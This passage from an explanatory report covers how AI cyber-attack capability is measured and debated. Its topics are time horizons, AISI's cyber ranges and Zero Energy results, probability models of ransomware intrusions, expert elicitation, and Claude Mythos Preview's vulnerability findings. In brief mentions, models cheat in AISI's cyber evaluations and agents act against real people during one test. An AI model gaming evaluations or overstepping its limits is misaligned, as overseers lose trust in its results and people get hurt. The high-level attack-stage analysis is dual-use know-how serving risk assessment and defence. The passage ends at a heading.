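Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. The slope sets how sharply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

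Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Time a human needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | 86% |
| 2.5 hours | 77% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so the slope times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of 10 hours, or about 2 hours. The same calculation gives a 95% horizon of 20 minutes. Someone could truthfully quote 10 hours for this model to alarm an audience, or 20 minutes to calm it.

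A horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the model works on it. A model with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in 40 minutes, or fail after 5 minutes.

AISI reports 80% horizons and normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

### What the doubling times imply

If a horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Over two years, a horizon of 16 minutes would reach about 2 hours on the slower trend and about 9 hours on the faster one.

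The faster estimate does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply 4.2 months on a different set of tasks. There is much less evidence for long tasks. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest took 12 hours, and few people had attempted them for comparison.

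Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the suite could not measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and when a model hardly ever fails, researchers can't determine how long tasks must be before it starts failing. AISI therefore declined to say whether the two models' results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

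Measured capability also depends on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than the longest task AISI had reported in May. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since then, the figure depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

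The posts AISI had listed by late November 2026 do not announce a newer doubling time. The evidence since the last estimate comes from harder cyber ranges.

### What practitioners find missing

The most common objection from practitioners is that nobody defends the target. In "The Last Ones", no analyst notices an odd login at three in the morning and disconnects the machine. The model loses nothing by being noisy either. It can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine on the network, and an alarm that would end a real intrusion has no effect on its score. (How quickly a small chance of detection adds up over 32 steps is a matter for the next section.)

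AISI concedes both points. It concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had already gained access to them. It said it could not be sure about well-defended networks, though some people who quoted the result were less careful about these limits.

Tests also give the model a clear goal. A CTF or a range with a planted route has a solution, so it makes sense to keep trying. A real intruder may spend a week on a network with no way through, and has to decide what is worth stealing. Finding the flag confirms success at once, whereas a thief with a stolen database may need days to find out whether anyone will pay for it.

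Many real targets are weak, which weakens the objection that the tests use weak targets. A small firm without a security team, such as a dental practice, also has no analyst on duty overnight. For such a firm, an undefended range may be a fairly realistic test, apart from the planted route. The objection applies much more to a large bank.

AISI has also tested models on a working system rather than a simulation. Its engineers asked several models to look for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's own research platform. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. AISI said that its engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but that a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI had invited the attack, which makes it easier than a real one, but nobody had planted the flaw.

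Some practitioners take the scores seriously. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, told Computing (*Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*) that the doubling rate was the detail that "should stop every leader in their tracks".

### The researchers' replies

Researchers answer that the tests also understate what models can do, mainly because evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use. A state with a large budget would not stop at those limits. AISI explains that the limits mattered little for older models, which lost track of their work and stopped improving, but newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite required at least 10 million tokens, and that no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Limits affect long tasks most, because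 the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a human needs.

OpenAI makes a broader version of the argument in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model can do. Better instructions, further training or different software around the model could bring out abilities that the testers missed.

The argument about budgets is strong for hacking puzzles but weaker for live networks. AISI itself found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, and may help less when feedback is late or absent. In a puzzle, the model can try an exploit and see at once whether it worked. On a live network, an intruder can set off a silent alarm without knowing it, and each further attempt risks setting off another.

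Researchers also argue that the trend matters more than today's score. If defenders made every attack hard enough to cut a model's horizon to an eighth, models would need three doublings to recover. That would take 14 months if horizons double every 4.7 months, or two years if they double every 8 months. On this view, the defenders left out of the tests would delay the danger but have little effect on whether it arrives.

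This works only if the skills that defenders demand improve along with the rest, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and found improvement in nearly everything except evasion, the skill that practitioners consider most important. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used software. Its average success rate in a set of long attack scenarios was 59%, against 27% for Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

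The evasion result comes from comparing two models on a small part of a 22-challenge suite, so it can't establish that progress in evasion has stopped. But it is better evidence about that progress than any number of doublings measured on undefended targets. Researchers who rely on the doubling trend would have a much stronger case if they could show a similar trend for undetected attacks.

Irregular grouped FrontierCyber's challenges by expected difficulty, but Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra also did better on the hard challenges (39%) than on the medium ones (30%). Evidently, it is difficult to predict which challenges will be hard for a model. The labels seem more reliable at the top of the scale, where neither model solved any "elite" challenges. Irregular also reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

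### Tests with stronger defences

In April and May 2026, AISI promised ranges with hardened networks, active monitoring and incident response, and it has delivered part of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and reviewed the design against likely threats.

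Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. At these prices, cost would hardly deter a criminal who also had access to the model without safeguards.

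This result partly answers two of the practitioners' objections, because the target was no longer weak and the models could not count on a planted solution. The models still had a set goal, though, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that no human team defended the network. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, which had advised AISI on its new ranges, accepted the result and stated its limits in the same announcement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said that it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and the NCSC told organisations to treat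 any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh, a security practitioner, made the usual practitioner's objection but still wanted organisations to act on the result.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment with live opposition, though the defenders are AI agents. To check that their AI attacker worked, the researchers first ran it against commercial practice networks that did not fight back, where it compromised every machine. They then designed a comparison in which the same attacker faces the same network with and without AI defenders, whose strategies grow more sophisticated, from guarding a single chokepoint to having an agent on each machine. Because the network stays the same, any change in the attacker's success must come from the defence. This is the right design for settling the argument about missing defenders, but it would not show how a model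 fares against experienced people who know their own network. AISI had published no range with a human defence team by the start of December.

### Errors in both directions

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that controlled tests give limited insight into real attacks, and it treats their results as open to error in both directions. A test can overstate the danger by leaving out obstacles or understate it by failing to bring out what a model can do, and Zero Energy probably did both.

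Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be fair for what the models can do once they are inside a network, but the results don't set a floor for breaking in from the internet, which Zero Energy did not test. In July, AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read the record of a run before accepting a success as evidence of the skill they meant to measure.

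AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker can. AISI used to allow internet access in some tests for that reason, but it tightened its controls after agents in one evaluation acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts. The precaution was necessary, but it makes the tests less realistic.

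Nobody knows how large these errors are, and they affect different parts of an attack, so they don't simply cancel. AISI plans to measure one of them in the next version of Zero Energy by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it. The difference in success will show how much starting inside helps.

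## From a test score to a successful attack: models of friction

Operational friction is the set of difficulties that a real attacker faces and a test can leave out. These include getting into the network, unfamiliar systems, alarms, segmented networks, mistakes, and the work of turning access into money. Because of friction, a model that does well at every part of an attack can still fail at most whole attacks. Rough numbers show how large this effect is, and why AI safety researchers and security practitioners can agree on the numbers but disagree about the danger.

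### The stages of an intrusion

Practitioners often describe intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as getting in or moving between machines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model nine kinds of attack. The non-profit SaferAI led the work, with co-authors from Cisco, RAND and Irregular, so both AI safety researchers and security practitioners contributed.

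In the scenario they studied most closely, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The group has already found an unfixed flaw in the firm's internet-facing software. It then has to complete nine technical steps and get the firm to pay. The table lists the researchers' best estimate of the chance that each step succeeds without useful AI, assuming that the previous step worked, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

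| Step | What can stop the attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in through the flaw | A late patch, a firewall, an unreliable exploit | 60% (25–90%) |
| Running malicious code | Antivirus, monitoring of each machine | 50% (20–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | Patches, well-protected administrator accounts | 70% (25–90%) |
| Mapping the network | Alarms set off by unusual searches | 85% (70–95%) |
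| Moving to other machines | A divided network, isolated backups | 65% (50–80%) |
| Gathering valuable data | Encrypted files | 90% (75–95%) |
| Keeping remote control | Filters on outgoing traffic | 90% (80–100%) |
| Copying the data out | Limits and alarms on large uploads | 85% (70–90%) |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | Offline backups, detection of mass encryption | 80% (60–90%) |
| Getting paid | A victim who refuses | 30% (15–50%) |

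Each of the nine technical steps succeeds at least half the time, but only 6.4% of attempts get through all nine. When the last step is added to these nine, fewer than 2% of attempts end in a ransom.

In the stages in the middle of the table, attackers spend most of their time figuring out unfamiliar systems. An intruder who controls one machine does not know what else the firm owns, which accounts matter or where the backups are. People do much of this work by hand, while software already handles the copying and encrypting. Murray and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on a small firm takes one person about ten days of work. A model that can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar network would save many of those days.

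Detection can end an attack at any step if someone acts on the alarm. Criminals have adapted by working faster. Secureworks, a security firm whose figures the study cites, found that the average time attackers spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023.

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts with few, guarded connections, so that an intruder on the sales office's computers cannot reach the backups. Speed and stealth help an attacker evade detection, but they don't help much against segmentation. If no usable connection exists, the attacker has to find another way across or give up. However, small firms often put everything on one open network, which is partly why the researchers give this step 65%.

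Getting paid is the least technical step of a ransomware attack. The victim may have a policy against paying, good backups or a professional negotiator, and a model that writes better exploits changes none of these. Groups that rent their ransomware also typically give its operator about a fifth of any ransom they collect.

### Ten steps and 200 actions

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances at each step:

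P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Detection works the same way. If each action has a 1% chance of getting the intruder caught, the chance of taking 200 actions unnoticed is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13%. The next table combines the two for an invented attack with ten steps and 200 actions.

| Success at each step | All ten steps succeed | All ten succeed, undetected | Expected successes over 1,000 targets |
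|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 4.7% | 47 |
| 95% | 60% | 8.0% | 80 |

In the middle row, an attacker with a very capable model fails about 95 times in 100 but still breaks into 47 of the 1,000 target organisations. A practitioner who defends one of those organisations may focus on the failure rate, while a safety researcher may focus on the 47 break-ins, and both are right. The researcher's figure depends on attempts taking little effort, and AI could greatly reduce that effort by doing work that now takes a skilled person days.

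The first column also shows why researchers care about modest gains in test scores. Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% more than triples the number of victims.

Practitioners can reply that the result depends even more on detection. If the chance of detection per action is 3% instead of 1%, an intruder goes unnoticed for 200 actions only 0.2% of the time. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the expected number of successes over 1,000 targets then falls from 47 to less than one. A noisy model is therefore much less dangerous than a quiet one with the same skills, so it matters a lot that the NCSC found current models fairly easy to detect, and whether the next models will be quieter. Skill can also help an attacker avoid detection by reducing the number of actions needed. At 1% per action, an attacker who needs 50 actions instead of 200 goes unnoticed 61% of the time.

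### One hard step

Suppose one of the ten steps, such as crossing a well-divided network, is much harder than the rest and succeeds only 20% of the time however capable the model is. If the other nine steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 2.7% of the time, leaving detection aside. If those nine rise to 95%, the attack succeeds 12.6% of the time. Even if the model never failed at those nine, the attack would succeed at most 20% of the time.

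Many practitioners reason this way when they hear about a new record on a hacking test. They ask which step limits attackers and whether the test measured it. If it didn't, the record may have little effect on the chance that a given attack succeeds. Defenders can use the same reasoning to decide where to spend money. Cutting the attacker's chance of getting through the hard step from 20% to 10% halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however good the model is at the other steps.

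The hard step limits the final success rate, but it doesn't cancel the improvement. The rate rises nearly fivefold, from 2.7% to 12.6%, and the same gains on the other nine steps would produce the same proportional increase if the tenth always succeeded. Over 1,000 targets, the expected number of successes rises from 27 to 126. A company that relies on one strong barrier is still much safer than companies without one, but an attack on it is almost five times as likely to succeed as before.

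The 20% figure for a barrier may also change. The barrier might hold because crossing it takes an unusual skill, which a later model could acquire, or because no connection exists, which more skill wouldn't change. The product rule doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to examine the barrier.

### Where independence fails

The steps of a real attack are rarely independent. A firm that neglects its patches probably neglects its passwords and backups too. Suppose that half of all firms are careless, and that attackers succeed at 99% of steps against careless firms and 81% against careful ones. The average is still 90%, but a ten-step attack now succeeds 51% of the time instead of 35%, because nearly all attacks on careless firms work. A calculation from averages therefore understates the number of victims and hides the fact that most of them are careless firms.

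Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. When every chance takes all the earlier steps into account, the product rule is exact even if the steps are not independent. The chances are then difficult to estimate, because an expert has to imagine the kind of firm in which the earlier steps would have worked.

Second attempts also help the attacker. Suppose the attacker in the 80% row of the table can retry each failed step once, each try takes 20 actions, and each action carries the 1% risk of detection. The chance of an undetected success rises from 1.4% to 6.5%, even though the retries create more chances of getting caught. Alternative routes have a similar effect, since two independent routes that each work half the time give the attacker a 75% chance of getting through.

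Shared defences, by contrast, reduce the expected number of successes. The figure of 47 is calculated as if each target defends itself alone. If the attacker worked through the targets one by one and the first alarm immediately protected all the others, the expected number would fall to about 0.05. Real warnings take hours or days to spread and never reach everyone, so the real number lies between these two figures. An attacker who can hit all 1,000 targets in one night can still expect close to 47 successes. This makes parallel attacks more worrying than the same number of attacks spread over a year, and it makes quick sharing of indicators of compromise more valuable.

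### What the nine experts did

The numbers so far are invented or describe a world without AI, but Murray and colleagues tried to estimate what AI adds. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had joined similar studies, and nine agreed. Those who accepted may have been more interested in AI risk than those who declined, and the researchers call the group a convenience sample.

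The experts considered only the ransomware attack on a small firm. For that scenario the researchers had already estimated the yearly damage without AI:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage = about $102 million

These inputs are very uncertain. The number of groups could be from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts from 75 to 500. Attackers don't publish their failures, so the researchers estimated one of their figures for attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which makes the estimate partly circular. As a check, they scaled the implied ransoms up to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it could also result from several errors cancelling out.

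To connect this scenario to AI, the researchers chose two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 CTF puzzles and records the fastest human team's time on each. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers picked five tasks of rising difficulty from each benchmark. For a given task, an expert assumed that criminals had an AI able to solve it and everything easier, then estimated how the odds of one step would change. Experts estimated changes in the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way.

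The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists three things an expert had to consider, in order, for each probability: what wider abilities the benchmark task implied, which of those abilities would help against the defences at that step, and which defences would keep working however capable the AI became. This is the same reasoning about hard steps, applied one step at a time by people who know the defences.

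Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and revised their estimates individually. The researchers combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's ranges, which preserves the disagreement that a simple average would hide.

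The researchers concede that neither benchmark suits two of the steps, moving between machines and negotiating a ransom. They used Cybench for the negotiation partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files.

### Where they agreed and where they split

The experts mostly agreed about how much AI would help attackers break in. They thought an AI that could solve only easy benchmark tasks would hardly help, but one that could exploit the harder flaws in BountyBench might bring the chance of success at this step close to 100%. Several also put the chance of success at the final step, encryption, near 100% for an AI that could solve the hardest tasks, since few small firms have the backups or monitoring to prevent it.

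Opinions differed widely on how much AI would help an attacker move between machines. Doubters thought that an AI might handle simple cases but would struggle to beat skilled people, and that its trial and error could set off alarms. Others pointed out that the hardest puzzles take a person hours of chained reasoning, and that an AI that can solve them should be very helpful inside a network. Some also believed that success in gaining administrator rights depends mainly on how the victim has set up its systems.

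The experts disagreed even more about how much AI would help attackers get paid. Some expected it to find more damaging files and write more persuasive threats, especially for criminals with poor English. Others doubted that AI's hacking skill would carry over to negotiation at all.

A different kind of objection concerned the number of criminals. A newcomer to ransomware needs technical skill, but also a reputation and contacts, which AI doesn't supply. One large ransomware operation, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts answered that newcomers could work alone with old, published ransomware code, but others doubted that victims would pay an unknown group.

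The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, imitate five security experts with different backgrounds. On the odds of each step, the imitations stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average, so their published numbers are a fair guide to the human ones. These are their most likely values for the five technical steps that AI might change:

| Step | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
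|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

If the other four technical steps stay as they were, these small gains raise the success rate of the whole attack from 6.4% to about 10% with the AI of late 2025 and to 13%, about double the original rate, with the stronger AI. But the uncertainty is larger than the gain. When Murray and colleagues sampled from the full ranges, the chance of a successful attack with late-2025 AI was anywhere from 0.4% to 15%.

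The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the imitations did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Since their estimates for the individual steps were nearly the same, the gap must come mainly from the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. Differences in these quantities also multiply, so if one person's estimates of all three are 60% lower than another's, the total is about 16 times lower. The experts were therefore alarmed mostly by the number of attacks they expected and the damage those would do, which puts them closer to the safety researchers' view than their estimates for the individual steps would suggest.

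The experts were least sure about these quantities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a value one third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. With only nine experts, a few such answers can noticeably change the result.

### Who called segmentation a barrier

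The study summarises its imitated experts as saying that network segmentation is a fundamental barrier that AI cannot overcome at any level of capability. The nine people agreed with each other far less, and some said that most small firms hardly segment their networks at all.

The agreement among the five imitations is weak evidence because they all came from the same model, and the researchers instructed one of them to be conservative about attackers' abilities and to stress layered defences. The underlying argument is still sound where a network really is divided, because an attacker cannot cross a connection that does not exist, but it doesn't apply to many of the firms in this scenario.

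An average barrier gives little protection, by the study's own figures. If attackers' chance of moving between machines stayed at 65% while AI made the other four steps in the last table certain to succeed, the whole attack would work 38% of the time, about six times the rate without AI. Segmentation severely limits attackers only in firms where it brings that chance far below 65%.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts predicted more damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, where they expected current AI tools to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The researchers suspect that part of this predicted decrease in damage is an error, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the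 original estimates and so left out some of the most damaging outcomes.

The number of attempts per group was also never the largest source of added risk in the imitations' estimates. The reasons given were that more attacks would attract the police and that groups would run short of infrastructure. If this is right, criminals with cheap AI would not attack 1,000 targets just because they could. But the imitations' estimates of such quantities were well below those of the human experts, so this result needs confirmation from people.

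### From estimates to thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and most of these thresholds describe an ability that the model either has or lacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds the published thresholds hard to apply. There is no agreement on how much counts as "meaningful" or "significant", and some thresholds leave unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert.

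Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI, when the relevant comparison may be with people who have no AI. Suppose each new model makes attackers 20% more effective than the last one did, and a company considers a 20% increase acceptable. After five models, attackers are about two and a half times as effective as at the start, though every release was within the company's limit.

Jackson and colleagues also criticize several thresholds for focusing on spectacular events, such as an AI breaking into a fully patched and well-protected network on its own. A company that watches only for these could miss AI making ordinary methods more effective, including phishing, the subject of their case study. Many practitioners would share this criticism.

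Jackson and colleagues found some attempts to set precise thresholds. The AI company Magic, for example, set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped this measure for reasons the researchers could not establish.

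They propose replacing yes-or-no cut-offs with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it and a table of probabilities for each. For example, an arrow might run from whether a model can evade detection to whether an attack succeeds. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others according to Bayes's rule. Murray and colleagues used such a network for their calculations.

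In an invented example, a company decides to add safeguards once the chance that an attack on a monitored network succeeds goes above 10%. It starts with a 20% belief that its model can evade detection. If the model can, attacks succeed 30% of the time, and if it can't, 3%. The starting estimate is then

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

The company now runs an evasion test. A model that can evade detection would pass 90% of the time, and one that can't would still pass 30% of the time, because the test is easier than a real network. If the model passes, the company raises its estimate of the chance that the model can evade detection from 20% to 43%. The estimated chance of a successful attack then rises to 14.6%, which is above the threshold. If the model fails, the estimated chance of a successful attack drops to 3.9%.

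The same network could include reports from incident responders, so evidence that practitioners trust would count alongside test scores. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a number of observed cases. Suppose an expert gives a step a 50% chance of success, and the network counts this opinion as ten cases, five of them successes. If investigators then learn of 20 real attempts, of which four succeeded, the combined estimate is nine successes in 30 cases, or 30%. With enough real cases, the expert's opinion barely affects the estimate.

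Few such cases exist for now, so most of the numbers in a network would be expert estimates. A threshold of 10% would look exact even though it rested on guesses. The network would at least make each guess explicit, so that others could challenge it. It would not show how much risk is too much, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single threshold.

### Have newer models overtaken the estimates?

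The nine experts' estimates are judgements about AI-assisted attacks, which nobody had measured, so they could all have been wrong even if they had agreed. The model behind the estimates assumes that criminals have full access to an AI's abilities, which overstates the danger wherever safeguards work, and it leaves out any improvement in defence. Other simplifications may understate the danger. The researchers say their method captures rare, extremely costly attacks poorly and cannot handle a wholly new kind of attack.

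The study's description of current AI is clearly out of date. In October 2025, the researchers illustrated it for the human experts with a Cybench puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes and a BountyBench flaw of below-average difficulty. Six months later, a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A ransomware group with access to the best models of late 2026 would belong much further up the study's scale, though results from simulated networks don't show exactly where.

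This doesn't make the estimates obsolete, because the experts also gave answers for harder tasks. A better model moves the forecast along their scale. But the scale may now be too short, since it ends with an AI that solves every task in two benchmarks. There are still harder tests of exploit writing. In ExploitGym, a model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must write a working exploit. Siddik reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). The targets include web browsers and the core of the Linux operating system. A ransomware group that relies on old flaws with published exploits doesn't need to do anything this difficult.

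In later tests, models have moved between machines unaided in cyber ranges, which has weakened the workshop's view that an AI would be of little help with this step. The worry that trial and error would set off alarms has held up better, because no range has yet had human defenders and Irregular found almost no progress in evasion between two recent OpenAI models. The doubts about reputation, contacts and ransom payments are unchanged, since none of these tests involves a criminal market or a victim deciding whether to pay.

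Murray and colleagues would prefer to measure uplift in experiments, but they note that these are expensive and, with a state's best hackers, practically impossible. The main alternative is to use records of real attacks, but investigators mostly see attempts that at least partly succeeded. Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too, which victims often miss and attackers don't disclose.

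## Software audits: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A software audit searches for flaws in programs that people already use. Audits avoid two weaknesses of cyber ranges and hacking puzzles, because nobody planted the flaws and a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. But most of the audits people cited in 2026 came from companies with something to sell.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. AI safety researchers and security practitioners have argued ever since about whether Mythos was far enough ahead of other models to justify limiting access.

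### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff ran the searches. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It either reported a flaw with a demonstration or concluded that there was none. To spread out the search, Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. A final copy filtered out trivial reports, and outside contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

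The flaws Anthropic named were old. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained one for 27 years, and an attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely. The flaw is subtle because triggering it requires a number to be both below one value and above a higher one. This is possible only when the number is so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wraps around, like an odometer rolling over. Anthropic found the flaw during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

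In FreeBSD, a related system, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in code for sharing files over a network. This mistake is much simpler, since the program accepts up to 400 bytes for a space that holds 96. Mythos also wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine, and no person helped after the initial request.

Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that they thought would be hard to exploit. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. It succeeded only when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, combining up to four flaws to gain full control.

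Anthropic feared a "tumultuous" transition and intended Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start on repairs. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

### From 198 reports to "thousands"

Anthropic also said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders couldn't check this, because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report existed in April. Until then, the fingerprint is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

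The estimate came from 198 of the model's reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, they would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the 89% rate may not carry over to those findings, because Anthropic had sent its contractors the reports that looked most serious. The sample was large enough, since a random sample of 198 would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

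Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a larger check, with figures up to 22 May. By then, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and accepted 1,726, or 90.8%, as real vulnerabilities. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119. Even if only half of those are real, the total is above 12,000, so Anthropic was probably right that there were thousands of flaws, though it is much less certain how many of them matter.

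### Four tasks behind one claim

Restricting Mythos protects people only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If models on sale in April could already do what Mythos did, Anthropic was withholding it from most defenders without denying attackers the same capabilities. But comparing those models with Mythos involves four tasks: finding a flaw, triaging it (confirming it is real and judging its severity), writing an exploit for it, and fixing it. An attacker has to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender has to find, triage and fix it. Older models could match Mythos at finding flaws but be far behind at exploiting them, which would still be a reason to restrict Mythos.

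In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos improved on the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In about 7,000 searches of open-source code, Mythos caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

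### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

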